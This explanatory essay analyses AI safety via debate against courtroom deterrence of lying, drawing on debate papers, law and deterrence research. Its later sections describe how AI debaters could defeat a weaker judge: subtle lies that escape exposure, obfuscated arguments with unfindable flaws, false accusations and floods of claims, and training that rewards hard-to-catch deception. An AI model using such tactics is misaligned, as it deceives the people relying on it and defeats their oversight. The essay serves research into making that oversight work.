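# Whether exposing a caught lie deters dishonesty in courtroom advocacy and AI debate

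## The claim that a caught lie loses

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that their trainers cannot check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, answer the same question and argue about it before a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the one the judge picks as the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. The method depends on the threat that if one debater lies, its equally capable opponent can win by pointing out the lie.

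Courts have long relied on a similar threat. Witnesses testify under oath, the other side questions them, and a witness who lies risks being disbelieved and prosecuted. In both settings, a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false and makes to get the listener to believe it. "Judge" here means whoever decides the contest, which is a person or a weaker AI model in debate and a judge or jury in court.

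### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction for step 4, such as Irving and colleagues' suggestion that the winner is the agent who "said the most useful true thing". In their running example, two agents debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side no longer expects another statement to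 change the judge's mind.

After training, users can stop at step 2 and take the answer, with no opponent there to refute it. So the method needs debaters that have stopped lying, and reliably catching lies during training is useful only if it produces such debaters.

The central claim of the 2018 paper is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it is true, the hope is that honest play will be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

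A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose each debater either is honest or lies, and two debaters who use the same strategy each win half the time. Let *p* be the chance that an honest debater beats a lying one. If refuting a lie is easier than lying, and the judge rewards the refutation, *p* is above 1/2. When both debaters are honest, one that switches to lying cuts its chance of winning from 1/2 to 1 − *p*, or from 50% to 30% if *p* is 0.7. When both lie, either one gains by switching to honesty. Mutual honesty is therefore the only equilibrium. Real debaters can lie in countless ways, though, so the argument requires honesty to beat the best lie available.

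For some questions, a false claim is easy to refute. Suppose Alice makes a false claim about how many prime numbers lie below about one million. She must also give a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts is too, and Bob picks out a false one. Alice then has to split that half. After twenty rounds a single number remains, and the judge, who has only added and subtracted so far, checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem from complexity theory. Given optimal play, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in a very large class called PSPACE. The same judge checking one debater's answer alone can settle only questions in the class NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy for human debates. It also assumes that Bob always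 knows which half is false. He may not know if the argument is obfuscated, meaning that it has a flaw neither debater can locate.

The paper's one measured experiment used images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as a judge that saw only six pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater each declared a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels. Accuracy was 74.4% without the advance declaration, because the dishonest debater could change its claim during the game. These results bear only indirectly on the central claim. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest one had to mislead with true ones. A search program also chose both debaters' moves, so the experiment did not show a debater learning to be honest.

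OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement of the paper, also describes an informal game that people at OpenAI played. Two players see a photograph that the judge cannot see. They may lie about it, but each can reveal only one pixel, and that pixel is always genuine. In one example, Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat and that a certain spot is its green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle she has drawn. Eventually they disagree about one pixel for which Bob has no plausible story, and Alice reveals it. The honest player tended to win, though OpenAI gave no counts. OpenAI added that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, out of fairness to the liar, because a detailed lie takes effort to construct.

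Theorists have since looked for a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium, in which honesty need only be the best reply to an honest opponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy on each question, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, and only on average across questions. That reply could depend on the lie in a complicated way, so the opponent had to find the right refutation each time. Both results are theorems about formal games and do not establish how often a human judge accepts a correct refutation.

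### The caught-lie rule

The 2018 paper suggested that judges could punish a debater whom the opponent reveals to be misleading, even if the original question then goes unanswered. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, turned this suggestion into a firmer instruction. It describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, in which people played every part. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or ask a new one to take over the conversation.

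Under the revised rules, the judge assumes that at least one debater never lies or misleads. The caught-lie rule follows from this assumption: a debater loses if the judge sees compelling evidence that they lied or misled. For the same reason, the judge can treat any claim both debaters agree on as true.

Barnes and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that detecting evidence of a lie can be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments. Suppose the question is whether the water level in a tub will rise when a floating iceberg containing an air bubble melts. A judge who remembers no physics can still see that a debater used "the iceberg" to include the air in one answer and exclude it in the next.

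The judge's assumption that one debater is honest may be false, since both may be lying. Barnes and colleagues accept this, but they reason that for honesty to be the optimal strategy, an honest debater has to beat every kind of dishonest debater more than half the time. Each of those matches includes an honest debater, so the assumption holds. How the judge treats two liars therefore doesn't affect which strategy is optimal. It may well affect training, a question they leave unresolved. Two copies of a half-trained model may both lie in most of their debates, and the rule doesn't ensure that the one that lies less is rewarded.

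The rule also gives debaters more to gain from falsely accusing an opponent of lying or error. If the judge believes the accusation, the opponent loses the debate even though the statement was honest and correct.

### How an adversarial trial differs

In an adversarial trial, the opposing parties present evidence and a neutral judge or jury decides. The Ninth Circuit's *1.21 Outline of Trial*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, gives the usual order. Each side may make an opening statement, which is not evidence. The plaintiff, who brought the suit, presents evidence, and the defendant's lawyer may cross-examine the plaintiff's witnesses. The defendant then presents evidence, and the plaintiff's lawyer may cross-examine. Finally, the judge explains the law, the lawyers make closing arguments, and the jury deliberates.

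In the U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Green* (1970), a case about a witness who had changed his story, Justice White listed the safeguards against false testimony. The oath impresses on the witness how serious the matter is and exposes him to a possible penalty for perjury, which is knowingly making a false statement under oath on a matter material to the proceeding. Cross-examination, which White described with the borrowed phrase "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", tests the story. The jury can also watch the witness speak. White's list gives the purpose of each safeguard but leaves open how well it works.

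Courts also separate two jobs that an AI debater combines. The Judicial Learning Center describes a witness as someone with personal knowledge of the situation who shares it by answering a lawyer's questions. The lawyer makes the arguments. According to a comment on the rules for lawyers that the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes, one reason not to let the same person do both is that listeners may not know whether to take a statement as proof or as an analysis of the proof. An AI debater asserts facts and argues from them in the same few sentences. It loses if the judge catches it lying, whereas a party whose witness is caught lying by a jury can usually still win on the rest of the evidence.

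Irving and colleagues still call legal argument a useful analogy, because experts in court explain technical details to judges and juries who don't know the field. They add that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", they contrast lawyers, who have to argue for the side that hired them, with AI debaters, who choose their answers and may both choose the same one. The game therefore doesn't require either debater to fool the judge.

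The heading is a little unfair to lawyers, who can defend a weak case by testing the other side's evidence without saying anything false. The contrast between courtroom advocacy and AI debate also applies more to the game as proposed than to the experiments above, which resemble a trial in that the researchers assigned one side to defend a wrong answer.

### Lies, misleading statements and errors

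A witness who saw the defendant at the scene lies if he swears the defendant was not there. Bob also lies when he calls the cat's eye a blade of grass.

A misleading statement is true, or too vague to be called false, but the speaker chooses it to produce a false belief. For example, a driver asked by a lawyer what he drank that evening might truthfully say he had a beer with dinner and leave out the whisky that followed. In the digit game, OpenAI shows a dishonest debater trying to pass off a 5 as a 6 by revealing genuine pixels along the bottom curve. The caught-lie rule covers such conduct in principle, but the opponent has to prove that the speaker meant to mislead, even though the statements were true.

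Even a debater with the right answer has some of this freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a formal debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities. If the opponent objects to a report, the judge checks it only to within a tolerance, so a debater can tilt every report slightly in one direction and still win. Each tilt conveys very little information, but the total that the debater can pass to the judge about some unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper analyses a mathematical model and does not measure how often language models behave this way.

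An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes. An eyewitness who sincerely picks the wrong man out of a line-up makes one, and so does Alice if she rules out Bali because she has never heard of expedited passports. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that debate experiments have treated anyone who defends the wrong answer as a liar. They point out that a debater that believes a wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one.

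To separate the two, Carro and colleagues first recorded which side four language models consistently took on 145 moral and opinion questions, and then had the models debate those questions. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own side, which the researchers read as support for the central claim. That support is modest because the questions had no agreed answers, and arguing less persuasively against one's own view is quite different from having an opponent refute a lie. A second AI judge, comparing arguments by the same model, even rated those against the model's own view as higher in quality.

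A lie and an error can look identical to an observer. Melvin Porter, the sixteen-year-old witness in *California v. Green*, told a police officer that Green had personally delivered marijuana to him. At a preliminary hearing a week later, Porter said that Green had shown him where to collect it from some bushes. At trial he said that he had been on LSD and could not tell fact from fantasy. He insisted that each time he had told the truth as he then believed it. The first two accounts conflict, so at least one was false, but we cannot tell from the conflict what Porter believed when he gave them.

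### From the lie to the penalty

Exposure means showing the judge that a particular statement is a lie. It is not enough for the opponent to know. Five things have to happen before the threat of exposure can deter lying.

1. The opponent notices the lie. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".
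2. The opponent pins the lie down to a claim definite enough to be false. The dishonest debaters of 2019 often escaped here.
3. The opponent shows the judge something that the judge can check, as Alice does with her pixel.
4. The judge believes the exposure. People tend to rate arguments by what they already think, so a lie that flatters the judge's opinion may survive a sound refutation.
5. The penalty outweighs what the liar could expect to gain.

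The first four steps determine the exposure rate, *d*, the probability that the opponent exposes a given lie and the judge accepts the exposure. This rate can be low even when each step is likely to succeed. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, *d* is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and about a third of lies go unpunished. At 70%, *d* is about 0.24, and the penalty has to deter a liar who expects to get away with about three lies in four.

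## When a lie pays: the chance of exposure, the penalty and the honest alternative

Whether an exposure rate of 0.66 deters a debater from lying depends on what they could have won honestly. A debater risks a lot by lying when their honest case is strong, but nothing when they would lose anyway.

### The condition for deterrence

The condition below is elementary arithmetic and not a result from the literature. Take a debater who cares only about winning and has to choose between an honest argument and a lie. Three probabilities matter:

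- *h*, the chance that the honest argument wins
- *u*, the chance that the lie wins if the opponent does not expose it
- *d*, the exposure rate (under the caught-lie rule, an exposed lie loses the debate)

The lie escapes exposure with probability 1 − *d* and then wins with probability *u*, so the liar's overall chance of winning is (1 − *d*)*u*. Lying fails to pay when this is less than *h*, which rearranges to:

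*d* > 1 − *h*/*u*

Suppose a lie wins 60% of the time if it isn't exposed and never wins if it is. If the honest argument would win 40% of the time, the opponent has to expose more than 33% of lies to deter lying. If it would win only 10% of the time, the figure rises to 83%. If it would never win, only certain exposure deters lying, because any chance of winning is better than none.

An exposure rate of 0.66 therefore deters the debater with a 40% chance of winning honestly but not the one with a 10% chance, and a rate of 0.24 deters neither.

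The formula treats *d* and *u* as fixed, but a liar can choose among lies. Bob, arguing for Bali, could say that expedited passports take two days instead of two weeks. That would help him more if the judge believed it, but Alice could refute it more easily. The condition has to hold for whichever lie gives him the best overall chance. The condition also assumes that the judge never mistakes an honest debater for a liar, since successful false accusations would lower *h* and make lying more attractive.

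### Penalties beyond the lost round

Now suppose that an exposed liar also pays a penalty *F* on top of losing. Count a win as 1 and an ordinary loss as 0, so that a penalty of 5 is worth five wins. The liar's expected payoff is (1 − *d*)*u* − *dF*, and lying fails to pay when:

*d* > (*u* − *h*)/(*u* + *F*)

The table gives the exposure rate needed to deter when an unexposed lie wins 60% of the time.

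| Chance of winning honestly | No extra penalty | *F* = 1 | *F* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Even a modest penalty makes a large difference to the debater with a hopeless case, who otherwise has nothing to lose.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, applied this kind of reasoning to crime in general. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by using the same time and resources in another way, which corresponds to *h* here. Offenders therefore differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but not necessarily in their basic motivation. Because enforcement also costs money, Becker has society choose both the probability of conviction and the punishment to minimize its total loss (Fleury 2019, *Crime and Punishment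 (Becker 1968)*).

A society can therefore expose fewer lies and still deter lying if it punishes the exposed ones more severely. For the debater with a 10% chance of winning honestly, exposing 83% of lies with no extra penalty deters about as well as exposing 9% with a penalty of 5, or 1% with a penalty of about 50.

The debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed does not allow this trade. An exposed liar loses only what any other loser loses, so *F* is zero and deterrence depends entirely on the chance of exposure. A witness, by contrast, may go to prison for perjury, and a lawyer caught lying may also lose their reputation.

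AI debate is a zero-sum game, so if designers subtracted extra points from an exposed liar, the opponent would gain those points. That would raise the reward for a false accusation.

A heavier penalty can also weaken deterrence by making judges less willing to punish. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), which combines a theoretical model with a laboratory experiment, considers cases of uncertain guilt, in which higher fines may make people less willing to punish. The exposure rate depends partly on whether the judge accepts the exposure, so raising *F* may lower *d*. Suppose a penalty of 5 comes with an exposure rate of 10%, just above the 9% needed to deter the debater with a 10% honest chance. Doubling the penalty cuts the required rate to about 5%. If judges' reluctance lowers the actual rate to 4%, the heavier penalty deters less than the lighter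 one.

Irving and colleagues suggest a milder change, in which the judge gives one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score. They point out that a player who is behind in the board game Go has reason to start a large fight, even if it worsens the expected score, because only winning counts. A losing debater may lie for the same reason. Scoring the debaters is meant to address this, but it requires more information from the judge than a verdict does.

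Suppose a debate is scored by margin, and a debater with the weaker case is certain to lose narrowly by being honest, scoring −0.2. A successful lie would score 0.2, a narrow win, and an exposed one would score −1. Lying then has a lower expected score than honesty once the chance of exposure exceeds one third. Under a simple win-or-lose rule, the same debater would lose anyway by being honest, so only certain exposure would deter the lie.

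### Chosen and assigned sides

How often an honest debater can expect to win depends heavily on who picks the answer it defends. Because Irving and colleagues let debaters choose, two equally skilled ones can both argue honestly for the right answer. Each then wins half the time, so *h* is 0.5. If unexposed lies win 60% of the time, only 17% of lies need to be exposed to deter lying. Even if every unexposed lie won, exposing just over half of them would be enough. Letting debaters choose their answers therefore keeps honesty rewarding enough that imperfect exposure can deter lying.

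A debater assigned the wrong answer has much worse honest options. It can concede or make whatever true points favour its side, but against a competent opponent both will usually lose. Because honesty gives it almost no chance of winning, lying is the better strategy unless exposure is almost certain, so the caught-lie rule alone gives this debater almost no reason to be honest.

Experimenters often assign sides deliberately. Irving and colleagues explain that people may be inclined to tell the truth even when lying would benefit them, whereas an AI system may not be, so an experiment that let people choose sides might never test a determined liar. In their six-pixel digit game, the dishonest side won only 11.1% of the time when it had to declare its digit in advance, so a debater free to choose would have done much better with the true digit. But the assigned liar could not choose, and rewarding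 it for winning would only teach it to defend false digits better.

Courts fall somewhere in between. A defence lawyer with a guilty client can still win honestly if the prosecution's evidence is weak. A witness cannot change what happened, so the facts largely determine what honest testimony is worth. Cooter and Emons (2000), in *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts*, give the example of a mother in a paternity suit who has had relationships with a poor young man and a rich old one, and believes that the poor man is the father. She would get a larger award by naming the rich one. No rule about who picks the question would make honest testimony pay her as much.

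Being able to choose an answer also doesn't help a debater who doesn't know the right one. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Without the requirement to argue for it, "I don't know" would win every debate and the method would produce no answers. If the judge gets the balance right, an honest debater with no answer can gain by saying so.

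The honest alternative can also get worse during a round. Once Alice has lied, admitting it loses the debate, so her best remaining move may be another lie to protect the first. Irving and colleagues consider using a separate agent for each step and scoring each step separately. The agent that speaks seventh would then have no reason to defend a lie told by the agent that spoke second. But a judge may find it much harder to assess a single statement in the middle of a debate than to pick an overall winner.

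### Certainty against severity

The formula treats the probability and severity of punishment as partly interchangeable, but people may respond to them differently. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought a change in probability affected crime more than a change in severity. As far as he could tell, no prominent theory explained why.

Later research on crime has mostly supported the judges' view. The U.S. National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises an earlier review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's 2017 review, *Deterrence*, supports this with a randomised trial in which police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by between 6% and 13%. Threats of longer imprisonment had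 less effect. In Florida, offending hardly changed when people turned 18 and became subject to the heavier penalties of adult courts. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years or more in prison, had more effect. People who already had two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, though the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

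These findings don't show that severity is irrelevant. In another trial Nagin describes, courts threatened people with a short jail term if they didn't pay their fines, and the threat was a powerful incentive. Nagin concludes that getting caught must have unpleasant consequences, but they need not be draconian. He thinks the deterrent effect rises quickly at first and then flattens out as sentences get longer. An exposed debater currently loses only the round, so the poor record of very long sentences is a weak argument against adding a penalty beyond that.

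The evidence that certainty of punishment deters is also narrow. Nagin points out that this certainty is a product of several probabilities, including those of arrest, prosecution and conviction, and that almost all the evidence concerns arrest. A person can lose a job or the respect of family and friends just by being arrested, but a debater loses nothing similar when the opponent notices a lie and cannot prove it. It is therefore risky to infer from research on policing that better lie detection by the opponent would be enough to deter lying.

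Experiments on lying itself have produced quite different results. Laske's *Essays in Behavorial and Experimental Economics* reports a study, conducted with Saccardo and Gneezy, of an online game between a sender and a receiver. The sender privately sees the roll of a ten-sided die and reports it to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then picks a number. If it matches the roll, the sender earns $5 and the receiver $15. Otherwise the amounts are reversed. Senders also start with $10, and the experimenters paid out these amounts to one participant in twenty.

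In most versions of the game, the experimenters audited some messages. They varied the chance of an audit from 5% to 50%, and fined audited liars either half their earnings ($12.50) or all of them ($25). Each sender faced only one combination of audit chance and fine.

| | Share lying at a 5% audit chance | Share lying at a 50% audit chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of half the earnings | 31.5% | 34.2% |
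| Fine of all the earnings | 24.7% | 23.0% |

With no audits, 51.7% of senders lied. Auditing clearly reduced lying, and a larger fine reduced it further. Making an audit ten times as likely had no detectable effect.

A direct test of certainty against severity had the same result. A liar whose message is believed has an expected payoff of $18.75 under either a full fine with a 25% chance of an audit or a half fine with a 50% chance. Under the full fine, 22.8% of senders lied, compared with 34.2% under the half fine.

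The senders evidently cared about more than money. An honest sender whose message the receiver followed ended up with $15, and a successful liar with $25. Lying therefore paid on average unless the chance of an audit exceeded 40% with the full fine or 80% with the half fine. Only one of the combinations, the full fine with a 50% audit chance, should have deterred someone who cared only about money. Yet most senders told the truth under each combination, and nearly half did so with no audits. Many people seem to dislike lying, so experiments on people may overstate how well weak threats would deter an agent without that dislike.

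People lied less at higher audit chances when they could compare the probabilities. When each sender faced the full fine and decided what to do at all four audit chances, lying fell from 19.8% at the lowest chance to 3.1% at the highest. Experience also made people more responsive to the audit chance. Laske describes a further experiment in which 929 people made the same decision for twenty rounds, learning after each whether there had been an audit. The audit chance again made no difference in the first round. Over the remaining rounds with the half fine, 29.7% of messages were lies when the audit chance was 5%, and 19.4% when it was 50%.

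Earlier experiments had mixed results, which Laske attributes partly to their design. They generally let participants compare several probabilities of being caught or play repeatedly. Even so, in a two-round tax game with 46 participants, the probability of being caught mattered and the size of the fine did not, while in a thirty-round experiment with 139 participants, fines were the stronger deterrent. People probably respond to a probability once they can compare it with another or have felt its effects, and a witness who testifies once in a lifetime has no such comparison or experience.

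### Bonds for witnesses

Courts could also adjust the penalty to the lie. Cooter and Emons propose that a witness with something to gain should post a bond, a sum of money that the witness forfeits if later evidence contradicts the testimony. The witness's expected loss should at least equal the gain from slanting the testimony.

In their worked example, a witness has seen something unfavourable to himself but isn't sure of it. Truthful testimony is worth 5 to him, while claiming, with the same uncertainty, that he saw something favourable is worth 7. Later evidence will contradict the false claim two times in three, so a bond of 3 costs him 2 on average, which cancels the gain from lying. A slightly larger bond makes honesty the better choice. This witness keeps the benefit of the false testimony even if he forfeits the bond, whereas a debater whose lie is exposed also loses the debate.

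The scheme also covers exaggerated confidence. If the same witness truthfully reports what he saw but claims to be certain of it, his testimony is worth 11 instead of 5. Later evidence will still contradict him one time in three, so with a bond of 18 he loses 6 on average, which cancels the benefit of overstating his confidence.

A bonded witness pays for incorrect testimony even if nobody proves that the witness knew it was false, which a perjury prosecutor would have to do. An honest but mistaken witness may therefore lose money too. Cooter and Emons would demand no bond from a neutral witness, such as a passer-by who saw a car crash, because the risk could discourage people from testifying when they have nothing to gain.

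Under the proposal, the opposing parties would also negotiate the bond. The side requesting it would pay the court a fair price, so a bond of 3 with a one-third chance of forfeit would cost 1. Paying the witness instead would defeat the purpose by compensating the witness for the risk. If a witness refused a reasonable bond, the court would give the testimony less weight. To decide what is reasonable, the judge would still have to estimate both the gain from slanting the testimony and the chance that the truth will come out. The paper only sketches this proposal and does not test it.

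Cooter and Emons acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. A bond doesn't make a witness disclose facts that no one asks about, and a party could secretly reimburse a witness who forfeits one. Some opinions are also too vague for evidence to contradict. For example, an economist who testifies that a company's market share is below 20% can always quibble about how to define the market. Cooter and Emons suggest asking instead whether at least half of industrial economists at major universities would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which the court can check.

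A more serious problem arises if the judge's finding decides whether the witness forfeits the bond. A witness with weak credentials may then avoid contradicting an impressive expert, even when the witness is right, because the judge will probably side with the expert. An AI debate that made debaters stake points on their claims would often have the same problem, because its judge usually has no later evidence. A debater would protect its points by saying what the judge is likely to believe.

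### How training differs from a threat

A threat deters people who predict that they could be punished. A witness imagines prison and decides not to lie, even without knowing anyone who was imprisoned for perjury. Training can change a model's behavior without the model predicting anything. Roughly, it makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in the rounds it won and less likely to repeat what it did in the rounds it lost. A language model may well have read about the caught-lie rule and reason about it, but its rewards in training depend on how the rounds turned out.

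If an opponent exposes a lie in 1 round in 100 and the lie wins 60% of the other rounds, it wins about 59 of every 100 rounds and loses about 41, only one of them because of exposure. Training therefore rewards the lie in most rounds. If honesty would have won only 10 of the 100, the model learns to lie without ever weighing the risk of exposure.

A large enough penalty could make lying a losing choice on average, but by the arithmetic above it would have to be about 50 times the value of a win. In training, it would also have no effect until a lie was exposed. At a 1% exposure rate, there is a 37% chance of no exposures in 100 rounds. The human players were told the chance of an audit and had twenty rounds of experience with it, whereas a training process can respond only to penalties that it applies.

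Training may also change which lies a model tells. Suppose opponents expose a crude lie 90% of the time and a subtle one 1% of the time. Exposed lies always lose, unexposed lies win 60% of the time, and honesty wins 40% of the time. The crude lie then wins 6% of rounds and the subtle one 59%, so training would discourage the crude lie and encourage the subtle one. The number of exposed lies would fall, and anyone counting them might conclude that the model was becoming honest.

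The best reply to this worry is that the opponent learns too. In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself, so when it discovers a subtle lie, it also faces opponents that tell the same lie and must find the refutation to win. The exposure rate may therefore rise during training. How far it can rise depends on whether the opponent can find a refutation that the judge will accept.

The improvement may not last, however. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, gradually forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. In this cycle, successful deterrence lowers the chance that later lies are exposed. One remedy is to keep a pool of opponents from different stages of training, so that debaters continue to face liars. DeepMind's first AlphaGo system used such a pool to learn Go,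 while later versions worked without one. Irving and colleagues warn that a pool might not prevent the cycle.

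## Why some falsehoods cost less to make than to refute

An opponent that improves during training will expose more lies only if it has the resources to refute them. Some false claims take almost no effort to refute. For others, a debater can fairly quickly build an argument whose mistake an equally capable opponent can't find, even when that opponent knows the conclusion is wrong.

### A false count of primes

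There are 78,498 prime numbers below 1,000,000. Suppose that in the prime-counting game from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims 78,499 because she counts 988,027, which is 991 × 997, as prime. If she gives the true count for the numbers below 500,000, which is 41,538, her total implies 36,961 in the upper half, one too many, and Bob says that the upper half is wrong. If she had overstated the count for the lower half instead, Bob would have named that half. After about twenty halvings, only 988,027 is left, a quick test shows the judge that it isn't prime, and Alice loses.

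Bob only says "upper" or "lower", but he has to be right every time. If he picks a range that Alice counted correctly even once, everything she says afterward can be true. If Bob guessed each time, he would reach the false number in about one in a million debates.

Bob can count the primes himself in a range this small, but not in larger ones. Irving and colleagues note that the number of steps in the best known method grows roughly with the square root of the range. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, that means about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could carry out, while the judge would still face only 200 splits and one test. Alice couldn't find the true count either, but she could make up a false one without it. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

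Irving and colleagues think that debaters can shorten many long arguments in the same way. Alice states what the first half of the argument establishes, and Bob chooses which half to discuss. If she claims to know the result of a long simulation, for example, she also gives its state at the halfway point, and they keep halving the disputed part until it is a single step. This works only if the simulation involves no chance.

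*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to ordinary work. One AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to a step that relies on a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. A human can check the version without understanding the rest of the code, but the reviewer had to know where the bug was for the debate to reach that check.

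### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can be sure that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Similarly, fast tests show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes, isn't prime. The tests don't reveal its factors, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a 2020 report on the debate experiments at OpenAI, use RSA-2048 to illustrate a tactic. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors. She picks a number *X* and claims that no factor is smaller than *X* and that no factor is larger. She chooses *X* so that, as far as anyone can tell, each claim is equally likely to be the false one. The honest debater knows that one of them is false, but he could reliably say which only if he could factor RSA-2048.

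The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest debater's case, which rests on a proof that the primality test works. She can say that some step of that proof is wrong, though she doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding an error in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence that there isn't one. They were worried about the physics questions they had studied, such as one about a melting iceberg and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every one of these questions, and the judge could not distinguish it from an honest argument. This was their own assessment of a small set of questions, and they gave no figures for how often experts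 failed to find the flaw.

A debater who has to defend an answer can use a fairly simple method. The debater finds a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then asserts both the claim and that it supports the answer. The debater then defends each of those assertions in the same way.

They also give a version in formal logic, which makes it easier to see why this works. Suppose the conclusion *F* is false, and *A* is a statement that nobody can settle. The dishonest debater asserts "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false and the second counts as true by the usual convention for "if" statements. So exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. She can split each assertion again using a new uncertain statement, which gives four assertions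 with one false among them. Seven rounds of splitting give 128 assertions, and she never needs to know which one is false.

In a simplified case, an argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. If neither debater knows which and the judge checks one step at random, the judge finds the flaw 1 time in 100, so the exposure rate *d* is at most 0.01. Assuming again that an unexposed lie wins 60% of the time, we can use the earlier condition for deterrence to calculate how many steps the judge would have to check for honesty to be the better strategy.

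| Chance of winning honestly | Exposure rate needed | Steps to check out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 0.17 | 17 |
| 0.4 | over 0.33 | 34 |
| 0.1 | over 0.83 | 84 |

If each check takes ten minutes, 17 checks take nearly three hours and 84 take fourteen. If the judge has time for only a few checks, even a debater who could do well honestly has a reason to obfuscate. A real obfuscated argument could also have far more than 100 steps, which would require even more checks.

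The judge can't distrust every long argument, because many honest ones are long too. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano show are incomplete, yet they already run to 20 or 30 claims with much of the detail missing. If 100 steps are each 99% likely to be right, independently of one another, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. If each is 99.9% likely, the chance is 90%. The judge therefore has to tell 99% from 99.9% on every step to know whether to trust the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in one of their examples, where the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably unreasonable.

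The false step may not be a lie. The dishonest debater correctly believes that each step is 99% likely to be true. She lies when she asserts the conclusion and when she claims that the argument supports it. If Bob found the false step, she could truthfully say that she hadn't known it was false. The caught-lie rule would then punish her only if the judge treated errors as lies, and such a judge would also punish honest debaters for their mistakes.

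Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument has to be small enough to search, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. They think many important decisions don't rest on arguments of either kind. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in a conclusion because of long experience, but unable to write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

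### Many claims and little time

A liar can also exhaust an opponent with simple claims. "Brandolini's law" is the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini's quip that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much effort as producing it. He had not measured this, and the ratio varies greatly with the claim. A single forged invoice refutes the claim that none of 500 invoices is forged, but completely refuting the claim that at least one is forged means checking all 500.

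Making many claims is more effective when the unanswered ones count in the speaker's favor. In American policy debate, a competitive format for students, judges usually treat an unanswered argument as conceded, so teams read out as many arguments as they can at great speed, which debaters call "spreading". If one team makes twelve points and the other has time to answer only eight, the remaining four stand, however weak they are.

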